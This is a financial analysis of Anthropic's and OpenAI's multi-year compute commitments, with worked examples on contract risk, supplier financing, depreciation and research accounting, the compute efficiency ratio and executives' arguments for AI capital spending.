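In its amended filing of November 2, 2026, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months from October 1, 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030 (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). Anthropic amended the filing again on November 10, raising the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the same 12 months and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, EconoTimes reported. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

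Anthropic can pay the first year's bill. At the end of September, it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, before the money from its public offering. Its ability to pay for later years depends on growth. Based on the November 2 figures, about $378 billion falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its third-quarter pace. This estimate is rough because Anthropic will probably sign more contracts and may not complete all its existing ones.

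The half due after 2030 is a smaller burden than its size suggests. If Anthropic paid it evenly from 2031 to 2045, it would be worth about $170 billion today at a 9% discount rate.

The firmest promises are to three cloud companies:

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
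| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The Google figure leaves out further chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

Fortune's Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, looked at seven large contracts in the original October filing. They came to $630 billion, and Anthropic could not cancel about $441 billion of that, or 70%. The 70% applies only to those seven contracts. The $441 billion is about half of the later $895.4 billion total, but the rest may also be binding. Anthropic can still leave any of the three cloud contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and it can drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft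 does not deliver, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

About $213.8 billion of the total is less certain, because it comes with termination rights or depends on conditions such as a partner's financing, finished facilities or regulatory approval. Being able to stop helps Anthropic if demand is lower than expected, but a partner's failure to find financing could leave it without capacity it needs. According to Patience, Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and up to $44.6 billion with another, Nscale, depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find. Such companies may find borrowing expensive, since the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, one of their best-known peers, already yield around 15%.

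### Renting at short notice

A lab that orders too little computing power can sometimes rent more at the last minute. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill. It said in the amended filing that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If the premium was 13%, the extra spending was about equal to the operating loss.

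Paying more in one quarter doesn't prove that Anthropic ordered badly. If a lab can always rent short-term capacity for e per unit, and e is below r, a shortage costs it only the premium, e − c, instead of the whole profit on a sale. The best long-term order then satisfies F = (e − c) / e. With long-term capacity at $0.40 and short-term capacity at $0.60, the lab should reserve 33 units and rent any more it needs. If the short-term price rises to $0.80, it should reserve 50. Short-term rental insures the lab against shortages, and a higher price for it makes long-term contracts more attractive.

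Flexible contracts are useful insurance only if someone has chips to rent. One of Anthropic's most flexible suppliers is SpaceX, which also owns a competitor, xAI. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the companies have two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice. That would come to $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's total compute cost in the third quarter. SpaceX could give notice on the first agreement in January 2027 and end it by early April.

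Little of the conditional capacity will arrive in time to fill such a gap. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion to fall due by the end of September 2027. It expects about $45.8 billion to fall due under its firmer long-term contracts over the same year, but it may need that capacity for growth.

Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity through Anthropic Direct, its dedicated infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In some cases, it will buy the chips itself and install them in data centers that other companies operate. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost, according to Tully. In the newsvendor model, the optimal order is larger when capacity is cheaper, but a lab that owns its chips also bears the loss if it buys too many.

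### OpenAI's changing totals

OpenAI has signed contracts of a similar size. On November 14, AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion in contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, using the full value of each contract and including amounts that are only upper limits. The Anthropic figure is lower than the one in its filing partly because AIStockWire counts data center leases separately. About $300 billion of OpenAI's total is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft.

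OpenAI has committed to more spending relative to its revenue than Anthropic has. Its contracts total about 20 times the roughly $36 billion of revenue it expects in 2026. Anthropic's total about 13 times its 2026 revenue, if its fourth-quarter revenue matches its third. Outsiders also know less about OpenAI's obligations, because it has not published a prospectus. Suppliers' filings and company announcements don't show how much of $688 billion in OpenAI's contracts the company could cancel.

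OpenAI's spending plans have changed several times since 2025. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, the company told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030. A July presentation listed about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Stan cautions that the July figure may cover more kinds of spending than the February one, so part of the increase may not be real.

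Over the same five years, OpenAI expects free cash flow of minus $278 billion, an improvement on the minus $305 billion it projected in May. It can spend more on compute while using less of its own cash because its partners finance much of the construction. One of those partners, Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, signed a letter of intent in 2025 to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. By early 2026, this had become a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

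### When suppliers invest in their customers

Suppliers that invest in a lab take on some of its risk. Suppose a cloud company spends $60 on servers for a lab and buys $30 of the lab's shares. The lab uses the $30 to pay its first bill and then fails. The cloud company has recorded $30 of revenue, but this was its own money, and it is out $60 until it can resell the servers. If someone else had bought the shares, it would be out only $30. The cloud company's shareholders and lenders therefore lose money on a lab they may not have chosen to invest in.

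Such support can also encourage a lab to order too much. Shareholders of a failed company lose their investment but do not owe its remaining bills. In the newsvendor example, owners with no savings and no future business to protect would order 71 units instead of 60, and their suppliers would lose about $4 on average.

Some suppliers have taken on large risks of this kind. A separate company with about $35 billion of debt bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies AI chips, guarantees $29 billion of that debt, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). Broadcom is also financing Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes, with 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, every $1 Anthropic borrows grows to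 $1.54 after five years.

Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, but in August 2026 it cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). Microsoft received about half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025 and also owns part of the company, so it could lose a major customer and an investment at the same time. Stakes in AI companies can also produce large gains. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain, mainly from its Anthropic shares.

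Amodei sees nothing wrong with these deals in principle. A supplier helps pay for a data center at the start, and the lab pays its share as revenue grows. Anthropic said that its relationships with the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which invested in its May 2026 funding round, would help it expand its computing power reliably. An investor in a lab has an extra reason to deliver chips on time. Anthropic can draw on its credit line from Amazon only as Amazon delivers the promised computing power.

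The deals would be more worrying if the labs' suppliers were also their main customers, because the same money could then circulate between them. But in 2025 OpenAI got only about 9% of its revenue from Microsoft and SoftBank, both of which are investors in the company. Anthropic's need to rent $5 billion of compute at short notice also suggests that the demand is real, though it may not be enough to pay for contracts that run into the 2030s.

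Some terms also protect a supplier at the lab's expense. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If Anthropic missed them, it could lose that funding just when it was struggling to pay its bills, and other lenders and suppliers would bear more of the loss.

Amodei warned that a lab could sign so many of these deals that it would need $200 billion a year in revenue by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's own commitments now imply that it will need about that much a year, on average, from late 2027 to 2030. $200 billion was more than 20 times Anthropic's annual revenue when Amodei gave the warning, and is about three times its current annualized revenue.

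## How company accounts record AI spending

A company that spends $1 billion on AI computing may report a $1 billion expense this year, or $200 million in each of the next five years. This depends mostly on whether it rents the chips or buys them, and on how long it expects them to last.

### Three ways to spend $1 billion

Suppose a lab rents $1 billion of research compute and uses it within the year. US accounting rules treat research as an expense in the period when it happens, even if the resulting model will earn money for years. The lab's profit and cash both fall by $1 billion.

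If the lab buys $1 billion of chips instead, it still pays the cash at the start but deducts the cost from profit over several years, as with any capital expenditure. If the chips have a five-year life, this yearly charge, called depreciation, is $200 million. Chips used for research get the same treatment, as long as the company could also use them for something else. Companies often buy chips while a data center is still being built and record them as construction in progress, according to an article reposted by Low (2025). Depreciation starts only when the equipment is ready for use, so the company can spend the cash many months before its profit falls.

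Rented inference compute is also an immediate expense, but customers pay for it at about the same time. At a 60% gross margin, $1 billion of it brings in $2.5 billion of revenue.

| $1 billion of | Profit in year 1 | Profit in each of years 2 to 5 | Cash in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented research compute | −$1.0 billion | $0 | −$1.0 billion |
| Purchased chips | −$0.2 billion | −$0.2 billion | −$1.0 billion |
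| Rented inference compute | +$1.5 billion | $0 | +$1.5 billion |

The table leaves out any later earnings from the research and the purchased chips. It also assumes that the lab pays its suppliers, and customers pay the lab, within the year. A lab that rents compute can still end up with capacity that customers don't use. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recorded the cost of cloud computing as the capacity became available, and compares the company to an airline that pays for its leased planes whether or not it fills the seats.

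Companies record direct equipment leases more like purchases than like cloud services. Anthropic has signed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that it will spread such costs over time, as it would for equipment it bought. Suppose a lab leases $1 billion of chips for five years at 9% interest and pays $257 million a year. If it paid the same amount for a cloud service, its operating profit would fall by $257 million a year. If the lease counts as a purchase on credit, operating profit falls by only $200 million, because the interest is deducted further down the income statement. Anthropic's operating profit could therefore improve as it moves from cloud services to leases, even if its compute gets no cheaper.

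### How long a server lasts

Depreciation depends on a company's estimate of how long its equipment will last. If a company buys $120 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, it deducts $20 billion a year. If it expects three years, it deducts $40 billion. If the servers earn $60 billion a year before depreciation, the company reports a yearly profit of $40 billion on the six-year assumption and $20 billion on the three-year one.

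If the servers stop earning money after three years, a company that assumed six will have reported $120 billion of profit, but its accounts will still value the now worthless servers at $60 billion. It has to deduct that $60 billion at once, which reduces its total profit to $60 billion, the same as if it had assumed three years. Its cash flow is the same in both cases. But investors who bought shares in year two, believing the company earned $40 billion a year, may have paid too much.

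The hyperscalers have mostly lengthened their assumptions. Their annual reports show these changes for servers:

| Company | Change in assumed life | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years | July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years | January 2023 |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | January 2024 |
| Amazon, some servers only | 6 to 5 years | January 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | January 2025 |

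In January 2025, Meta lengthened the useful life it assumes for servers, while Amazon shortened its own estimate, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Meta expected its change to cut depreciation by about $2.9 billion that year, and Amazon expected its change to reduce operating profit by about $0.7 billion. Both estimates could be right if the companies use their servers differently, because useful life is how long an asset will bring in cash for the company that owns it. KPMG, writing about licensed data, distinguishes this from the asset's economic life.

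In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits this way. He argued that Nvidia releases new chips so often that the equipment should be depreciated over two to three years. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate profits by about 27% at Oracle and 21% at Meta.

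Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still in heavy use. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, said that its A100s were fully booked and that when the contract for a batch of newer H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Both companies profit when people believe that chips last, though the price Intrator cited is harder to dismiss than a general assurance. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being very profitable.

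Both sides could be right. Suppose a new chip rents for $2 an hour and costs $0.50 an hour to run, and its rental price falls by 20% a year. The rent covers the running costs for a little over six years, so the owner has good reason to keep the chip that long. But about 77% of its six-year earnings after running costs come in the first three years, while a company that spreads the purchase price evenly over six years deducts only half of it in that time. For the $120 billion of servers, matching depreciation to earnings would mean deducting about $93 billion in the first three years instead of $60 billion. If the rental price fell by 30% a year, the chip would stop covering its running costs after just under four years.

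The size of the distortion also depends on growth. A company that buys $120 billion of servers every year deducts $60 billion in the third year if it assumes a six-year life, and $120 billion if it assumes a three-year life. By the sixth year, it deducts $120 billion either way, because the six-year schedule now covers six years of purchases instead of three. The longer life raises reported profits only while spending is rising, and the hyperscalers' spending has risen very fast. If half of the roughly $740 billion they planned to spend in 2026 went on servers, a three-year life would add about $62 billion a year to depreciation on that year's purchases alone. On Burry's assumptions, the distortion is therefore probably larger now than his estimate suggested.

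Demand in 2026 has helped older chips keep earning revenue. Anthropic paid a premium to rent compute at short notice in the third quarter, which suggests that few good chips were idle. Its agreements with SpaceX give it capacity in Colossus 1, a data center where xAI began using Nvidia chips in 2024. One agreement, at $1.25 billion a month, runs through May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. The oldest of those chips would then be nearly five years old. However, either side can cancel, and a shortage keeps prices higher for old chips as well as new ones. Once supply catches up with demand, or when a data center runs short of electricity, owners may prefer to replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt.

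Outsiders can't easily test a company's assumption. In the article that Low reposted, Ravi Gomatam of Zion Research Group, which studies accounting and tax, said companies disclose very little about their experience using chips. A company could help by publishing what its three- and four-year-old chips earn, not only how many it still runs. The article also cites figures from the research firm Ideagen showing that public companies changed their estimates of asset lives 79 times in 2024, the most since at least 2020. Many of the changes lengthened the estimated lives of servers and networking equipment.

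### Treating research as an asset

A hyperscaler can spread the cost of a server over six years, while a lab has to deduct the cost of an experiment at once, even if the findings stay useful for just as long. Reported profit is therefore too low for a company whose research spending is growing and will pay off later. According to Sparrow, in *On the BEA, §174, and the balance sheet*, the US government's economic statisticians have treated research as an investment since 2013, and international accounting rules let companies list some development costs as assets.

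Investors can make a similar adjustment themselves. Sparrow describes the method of Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University. The analyst chooses a useful life for research, typically five years for software, adds this year's research back to profit, and then deducts an equal share of the research from each earlier year within that life. If R₀ is this year's research spending, R₁ is last year's, and so on, and the life is n years, then

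Adjusted profit = reported profit + R₀ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Suppose a lab's research spending has doubled every year for five years, from $0.25 billion to $8 billion, and it reports an operating loss of $2 billion.

| Assumed life of research | Added back | Deducted for earlier years | Adjusted operating profit | Research asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as reported) | $0 | $0 | −$2.0 billion | $0 |
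| 1 year | $8.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 2 years | $8.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 5 years | $8.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $4.5 billion | $12.9 billion |

The research asset is the part of past research spending that the analyst has not yet deducted. If the analyst spreads that spending over five years, the lab's $2.0 billion loss becomes a $4.5 billion profit, although its cash does not change. Most of the improvement comes from growth in spending. If the lab had spent $8 billion every year, the analyst would add back $8 billion and deduct $8 billion, and the loss would stay at $2.0 billion.

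GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only about four months. If research stayed useful for only that long, the lab would use up most of each year's research before the year ended, so the yearly formula would not apply. If the lab spent evenly through each year, about a sixth of the year's research spending would remain on its books at the end of December. It could carry $1.3 billion into next year but would have to deduct about $0.7 billion left over from last year, so its loss would shrink only to about $1.3 billion.

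Four months is probably too short a period for writing off all research spending. The final training run loses most of its value when customers move to the next model, but a better training method can also be used for that model and several after it. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so an analyst could write them off within months and spread the rest over a longer period. Five years seems long, because competitors can learn many of the same methods sooner.

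The calculation also assumes that research is worth what it cost. A lab that spent $8 billion on failed experiments would get the same favorable adjustment as one that spent it on a breakthrough. The adjustment helps when comparing a lab with a company that buys its assets rather than developing them, but an investor still needs other evidence that the research will earn a return.

### Anthropic's 2026 accounts

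Anthropic's quarterly results show how much these accounting choices matter. Rijo gives exact revenue and operating results from the amended prospectus, and the research firm Sacra's profile of Anthropic gives the third-quarter compute expense. The second-quarter compute expense is revenue divided by Anthropic's published ratio of revenue to compute expense, and the adjusted figures are calculated from its published margins.

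| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Other operating expenses | $5.03 billion | $7.66 billion |
| **Operating profit** | **$0.97 billion** | **−$0.57 billion** |
| Costs that Anthropic excludes | about $1.2 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| **Adjusted operating profit** | **about $2.2 billion** | **about $2.5 billion** |
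| Adjusted margin | 19% | 15% |

Auditors have checked Anthropic's annual accounts, but not these quarterly figures.

Anthropic's compute expense rose 77% in the third quarter, while its revenue rose 47%. The company attributed its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, close to the second quarter's 8.4%.

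The adjusted margin excludes the charitable charges and share-based pay. It still fell because it includes the expensive short-term compute. The excluded costs use no cash, but shareholders still bear them. If a company with 100 shares gives employees two more, each existing share falls from 1% of the company to about 0.98%. The donation charge may be unusual, but Anthropic will have to keep paying its researchers, and those who did not receive shares would presumably want more cash. An investor can therefore reasonably accept excluding the donation charge but not share-based pay. Apart from the $2.0 billion donation charge, third-quarter exclusions were about $1.1 billion, presumably nearly all share-based pay.

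The definition can also cause confusion. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg in October, gave an adjusted margin of 11% on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. The amended prospectus gave 15% on only slightly higher revenue. The difference is about $0.7 billion of profit, so Anthropic must have either revised its costs or excluded more of them.

Anthropic's cash flow was better than its operating profit. According to Tully, its operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026 and its capital expenditure was $482 million, which left about $3.45 billion of free cash flow. Sacra puts operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for the first nine months, including about $2.7 billion in the third quarter. Cash flow was positive despite the operating loss because the costs that used no cash were larger than the loss. Anthropic also earned $2.4 billion of interest over the nine months, according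 to Strauss and O'Reilly. That interest was earned on money from investors, so it does not show that selling AI is profitable.

### A $104 billion loss without the cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104.0 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from convertible notes and similar contracts. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that will become ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the share price rises to $30, the company owes the investor shares worth $300 and records a $200 loss, even though it pays nothing and its business may be doing very well.

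*AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded a charge of about $72.4 billion on the notes and similar instruments in the first half of the year, and another $8.8 billion on agreements to sell notes. Anthropic's operating loss for the same six months was only $0.7 billion.

Investors are right to ignore these charges when judging how well Anthropic sells AI, but the notes did cost its other shareholders something. In the example, the company gave up ten shares for $100. If it could have waited until the price reached $30, it would have needed to sell only three and a third shares, but it might not have reached that price without the money. Once a note has turned into shares, later increases in the share price cause no more of these charges.

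### Revenue through cloud partners

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude to their own customers and keep a share. A lab can record such sales in two ways.

If a customer pays $100 for an AI lab's product through a cloud company that keeps $20, a lab that counts the whole payment reports $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while one that counts only its own share reports $80 of revenue and no expense. Profit is the same, but the first method makes the company look bigger and lowers its profit margin. If Anthropic counts whole payments and partners kept 20% of the payments on 40% of its sales, its second-quarter revenue after their share would have been about $10.6 billion instead of $11.6 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each partner or earns through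 each, so investors can't calculate the actual adjustment.

### What the compute efficiency ratio leaves out

Anthropic divides its revenue by its spending on compute and infrastructure and calls the result compute efficiency. A ratio of 2 means it earned $2 of revenue for every dollar of that spending.

| Quarter | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $0.67 or $0.69 |
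| First quarter of 2026 | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.72 |

The first-quarter figures follow from the spending and revenue that Parekh and Sacra report. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Tully gives Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending as 67 cents but also gives a ratio of 0.69, and these can't both be right. Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion for the year and $2.545 billion for the first nine months, leaving $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. Compute spending was therefore $3.04 billion if the ratio was 0.67, or $2.96 billion if it was 0.69, a difference of less than $90 million. The exact compute expense for that quarter would show which ratio is right. Either way, Anthropic spent about $3.0 billion on compute, and its revenue covered only about two-thirds of that.

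The improvement by mid-2026 was large, but the ratio can't show where it came from, because it combines research and inference compute. Sacra cautions that the spending goes beyond serving customers and that the ratio does not establish a gross margin. Consider two labs with $100 of revenue and $48 of compute:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | $15 | $40 |
| Research compute | $33 | $8 |
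| Compute efficiency | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Revenue left after inference compute | $85 | $60 |
| Extra inference compute if sales double | $15 | $40 |

Lab A has a very profitable product and spends heavily on the next one. Lab B has higher serving costs and may be falling behind on research. Lab A would gain far more than Lab B from growing or from cutting research.

Anthropic's total compute cost 48% of revenue in the second quarter. The part used to serve customers therefore cost at most that much, leaving at least 52% of revenue after paying for it.

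Palazzolo's article about the filing, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher figure in its title. If 85% is the share of revenue left after inference compute, and it applies to the second quarter, serving customers cost about $1.7 billion and roughly $3.8 billion went to research and other infrastructure. Anthropic would then resemble Lab A. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on press reports from late 2025, put Anthropic's gross margin that year at 40%, with $4.1 billion spent on training and $2.7 billion on inference.

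Without the split, an investor also can't tell why efficiency fell in the third quarter. Anthropic attributed the drop in its adjusted margin largely to short-term compute. To keep the ratio at 2.08, it would have needed to spend about $1.7 billion less on compute. Short-term compute could explain that whole difference only if it cost about 50% more than long-term capacity. Lower prices explain a little of the drop. Nolan reported Anthropic's estimate that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and adding that back would raise the ratio to about 1.78. More research could explain much of the rest, which would be better news for shareholders than a rise in the cost of serving customers.

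Strauss and O'Reilly want the securities regulator to require AI companies to report the number of tokens they process and their revenue and cost per token, much as oil producers report barrels, prices and production costs. They also want a common definition of a token, so that investors can compare companies. Cost per token would help separate inference costs from research costs, but a large model's tokens can cost many times as much to produce as a small model's. A lab that shifted its customers to cheaper models would report a lower average cost even if no model had become more efficient, so investors would need the figures for each class of model.

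## How executives justify the spending to shareholders

A company's accounts can't show whether this year's research will earn a return, so executives also justify the spending on earnings calls, in letters and in prospectuses. They mostly give four reasons: spending too little is riskier than spending too much, customers want more than the companies can supply, revenue grows with computing power, and AI will soon speed up AI research.

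### The risk of spending too little

On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. About a week later, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders that he would rather build capacity before Meta needed it than too late.

Competition explains much of this spending. Suppose two companies each earn $100 and can each spend $50 on AI. A company that spends gains $10 of new profit and takes another $60 from its competitor. If both spend, the $60 gains cancel out.

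| | Company B holds back | Company B spends |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A holds back** | A earns $100, B earns $100 | A earns $40, B earns $120 |
| **Company A spends** | A earns $120, B earns $40 | A earns $60, B earns $60 |

Whatever B does, A earns $20 more by spending, and the same is true for B. So both spend and earn $60, although each would have earned $100 if neither had spent.

Let c be the cost, g the new profit that spending creates and s the profit it takes from the competitor. Spending is right for each company if

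g + s > c

but it is right for the two companies' owners as a group only if g > c. In the table, g + s is $70, so each company should spend as long as the cost is below that. If the cost rose to $80, A should hold back even if B spent, because it would earn $30 by spending and $40 by holding back. If the spending created $70 of new profit instead of $10, both companies would earn $120 and there would be no conflict.

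Many shareholders own both companies, for example through an index fund. The two companies together earn $200 if neither spends and $120 if both do. When Alphabet tells its shareholders that it must not fall behind Meta, it is partly proposing to take profit from a company many of them also own.

Two companies that face the same choice every year might do better if each held back on spending for as long as the other did. A company that stopped holding back would earn an extra $20 in the first year, but this would cost it $40 in every later year, once the other responded. In practice, data centers take so long to build that a company may not notice a competitor's spending until it is too late to match it. There are also more than two companies, and antitrust law generally stops them from agreeing to limit capacity.

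Pichai compared the sizes of two losses, but shareholders also need to know how likely each one is. Suppose Alphabet would lose $300 billion if it built too little and demand was high, and $100 billion if it built too much and demand was low. Building would then be the better choice only if the chance of high demand was above 25%.

Whether the spending is justified also depends on the amount. Alphabet's capital expenditure was about $13 billion a quarter when Pichai made that remark. Two years later, it raised its forecast for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, or about $51 billion a quarter, and its shares fell 7% that week. Its free cash flow had also turned negative for the first time since it went public, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). A good argument for spending the first $13 billion a quarter does not necessarily justify the next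 $38 billion. The company presumably built the data centers it was surest of filling first, and it would now lose more if demand were weaker than expected.

Meta would have a harder time recovering from overbuilding than Alphabet. Google Cloud rents computing power to other companies and earned $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 82% from a year earlier. As of July, Meta did not rent out its capacity, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Its free cash flow fell 91% to $784 million in the second quarter. On an October 2025 earnings call, Zuckerberg said Meta's existing business could use any extra compute profitably, and that in the worst case Meta would pause building and grow into what it had. Waiting to use spare capacity works better for buildings and power connections than for chips, which make up most of the cost of a data center and lose value while they sit unused.

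### Orders not yet filled

Cloud companies can also point to their contracted backlog, which they report as remaining performance obligations. This is revenue from signed contracts that the company has not yet earned. If a customer signs a five-year contract for $100 a year, the backlog rises by $500, then falls by $100 a year as the company delivers the service.

Backlog is better evidence of demand than a forecast, but it can grow without any increase in yearly demand. The same customer would have added $1,000 to the backlog by signing for ten years, without using more computing in any one year. Customers who pay only for what they use add nothing to the backlog, however much they use.

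Backlog also leaves out the cost of delivering the service. Oracle's backlog rose 363% to $638 billion in its fiscal year to May 2026. That was about 35 times the year's revenue from its cloud infrastructure business. To fill those orders, Oracle spent $55.6 billion on capital expenditure, and its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reported.

Much of the backlog comes from two customers. On its January 2026 earnings call, Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $625 billion, about 45% of it from OpenAI. Anthropic had promised Microsoft another $30 billion. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitment to Google at $114.5 billion before the November amendment raised it. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion.

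| Company | Backlog | Date | Owed by OpenAI and Anthropic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $514 billion | June 2026 | $114.5 billion (Anthropic only) | 22% |
| Microsoft | $625 billion | December 2025 | about $311 billion | 50% |
| Oracle | $638 billion | May 2026 | up to $300 billion (OpenAI only) | up to 47% |

The two labs owe up to about $725 billion of the $1.78 trillion combined backlog, or 41%. These figures are approximate because the dates differ and the companies may not count every contract in full. If the labs paid only half of what they owe, the backlog would shrink by about a fifth. Oracle would have the most trouble, since it would lose nearly a quarter of its orders after borrowing to build for them.

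OpenAI's ability to pay Oracle depends on very fast growth. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the companies' contract would start in 2027 and run for about five years. Spread evenly, the payments would be $60 billion a year, or 57% of the $105 billion of revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2027. The first payments will probably be smaller, because the data centers will open gradually, but OpenAI also has to pay Microsoft and its other suppliers.

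Anthropic has given more evidence about its customers. According to Rijo, those who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, and more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* that two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Anthropic has also committed to pay suppliers about $83 for every dollar its customers have committed to pay it, so a cloud company with a binding contract from Anthropic still depends on businesses that can stop paying at short notice.

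Even a real capacity shortage exists only at current prices. A company that can't serve all its customers would normally raise prices, or at least not cut them. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and of its cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). OpenAI had recently reduced its serving costs by 20%, which might explain the cut for Terra but not the one for Luna. It may have had compute to spare for Luna, or it may have been responding to cheaper competitors. The evidence of a shortage is stronger for Anthropic, which paid a premium for short-term compute in the same quarter.

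### OpenAI's revenue and compute

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, makes a more ambitious argument, which is that computing power determines how much the company can earn. As Friar wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute." The essay, published in January, gives compute as the electrical power of the data centers OpenAI uses and revenue as an annualized rate:

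| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, in gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Annualized revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | more than $20 billion |
| Revenue per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | about $10.5 billion |

The revenue figures are annualized, so they are higher than what OpenAI actually earned, which was about $13.1 billion in 2025. Friar repeated in *The Work Now Within Reach* (September 2026) that revenue pays for more research and infrastructure, but did not update either series.

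The two rows match closely, but any two quantities that grow steadily will seem to move together over three years. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh. On a logarithmic scale, which compares percentage growth, OpenAI's compute has a correlation of more than 0.999 with both its own revenue and Anthropic's, even though nobody thinks OpenAI's data centers produced Anthropic's sales.

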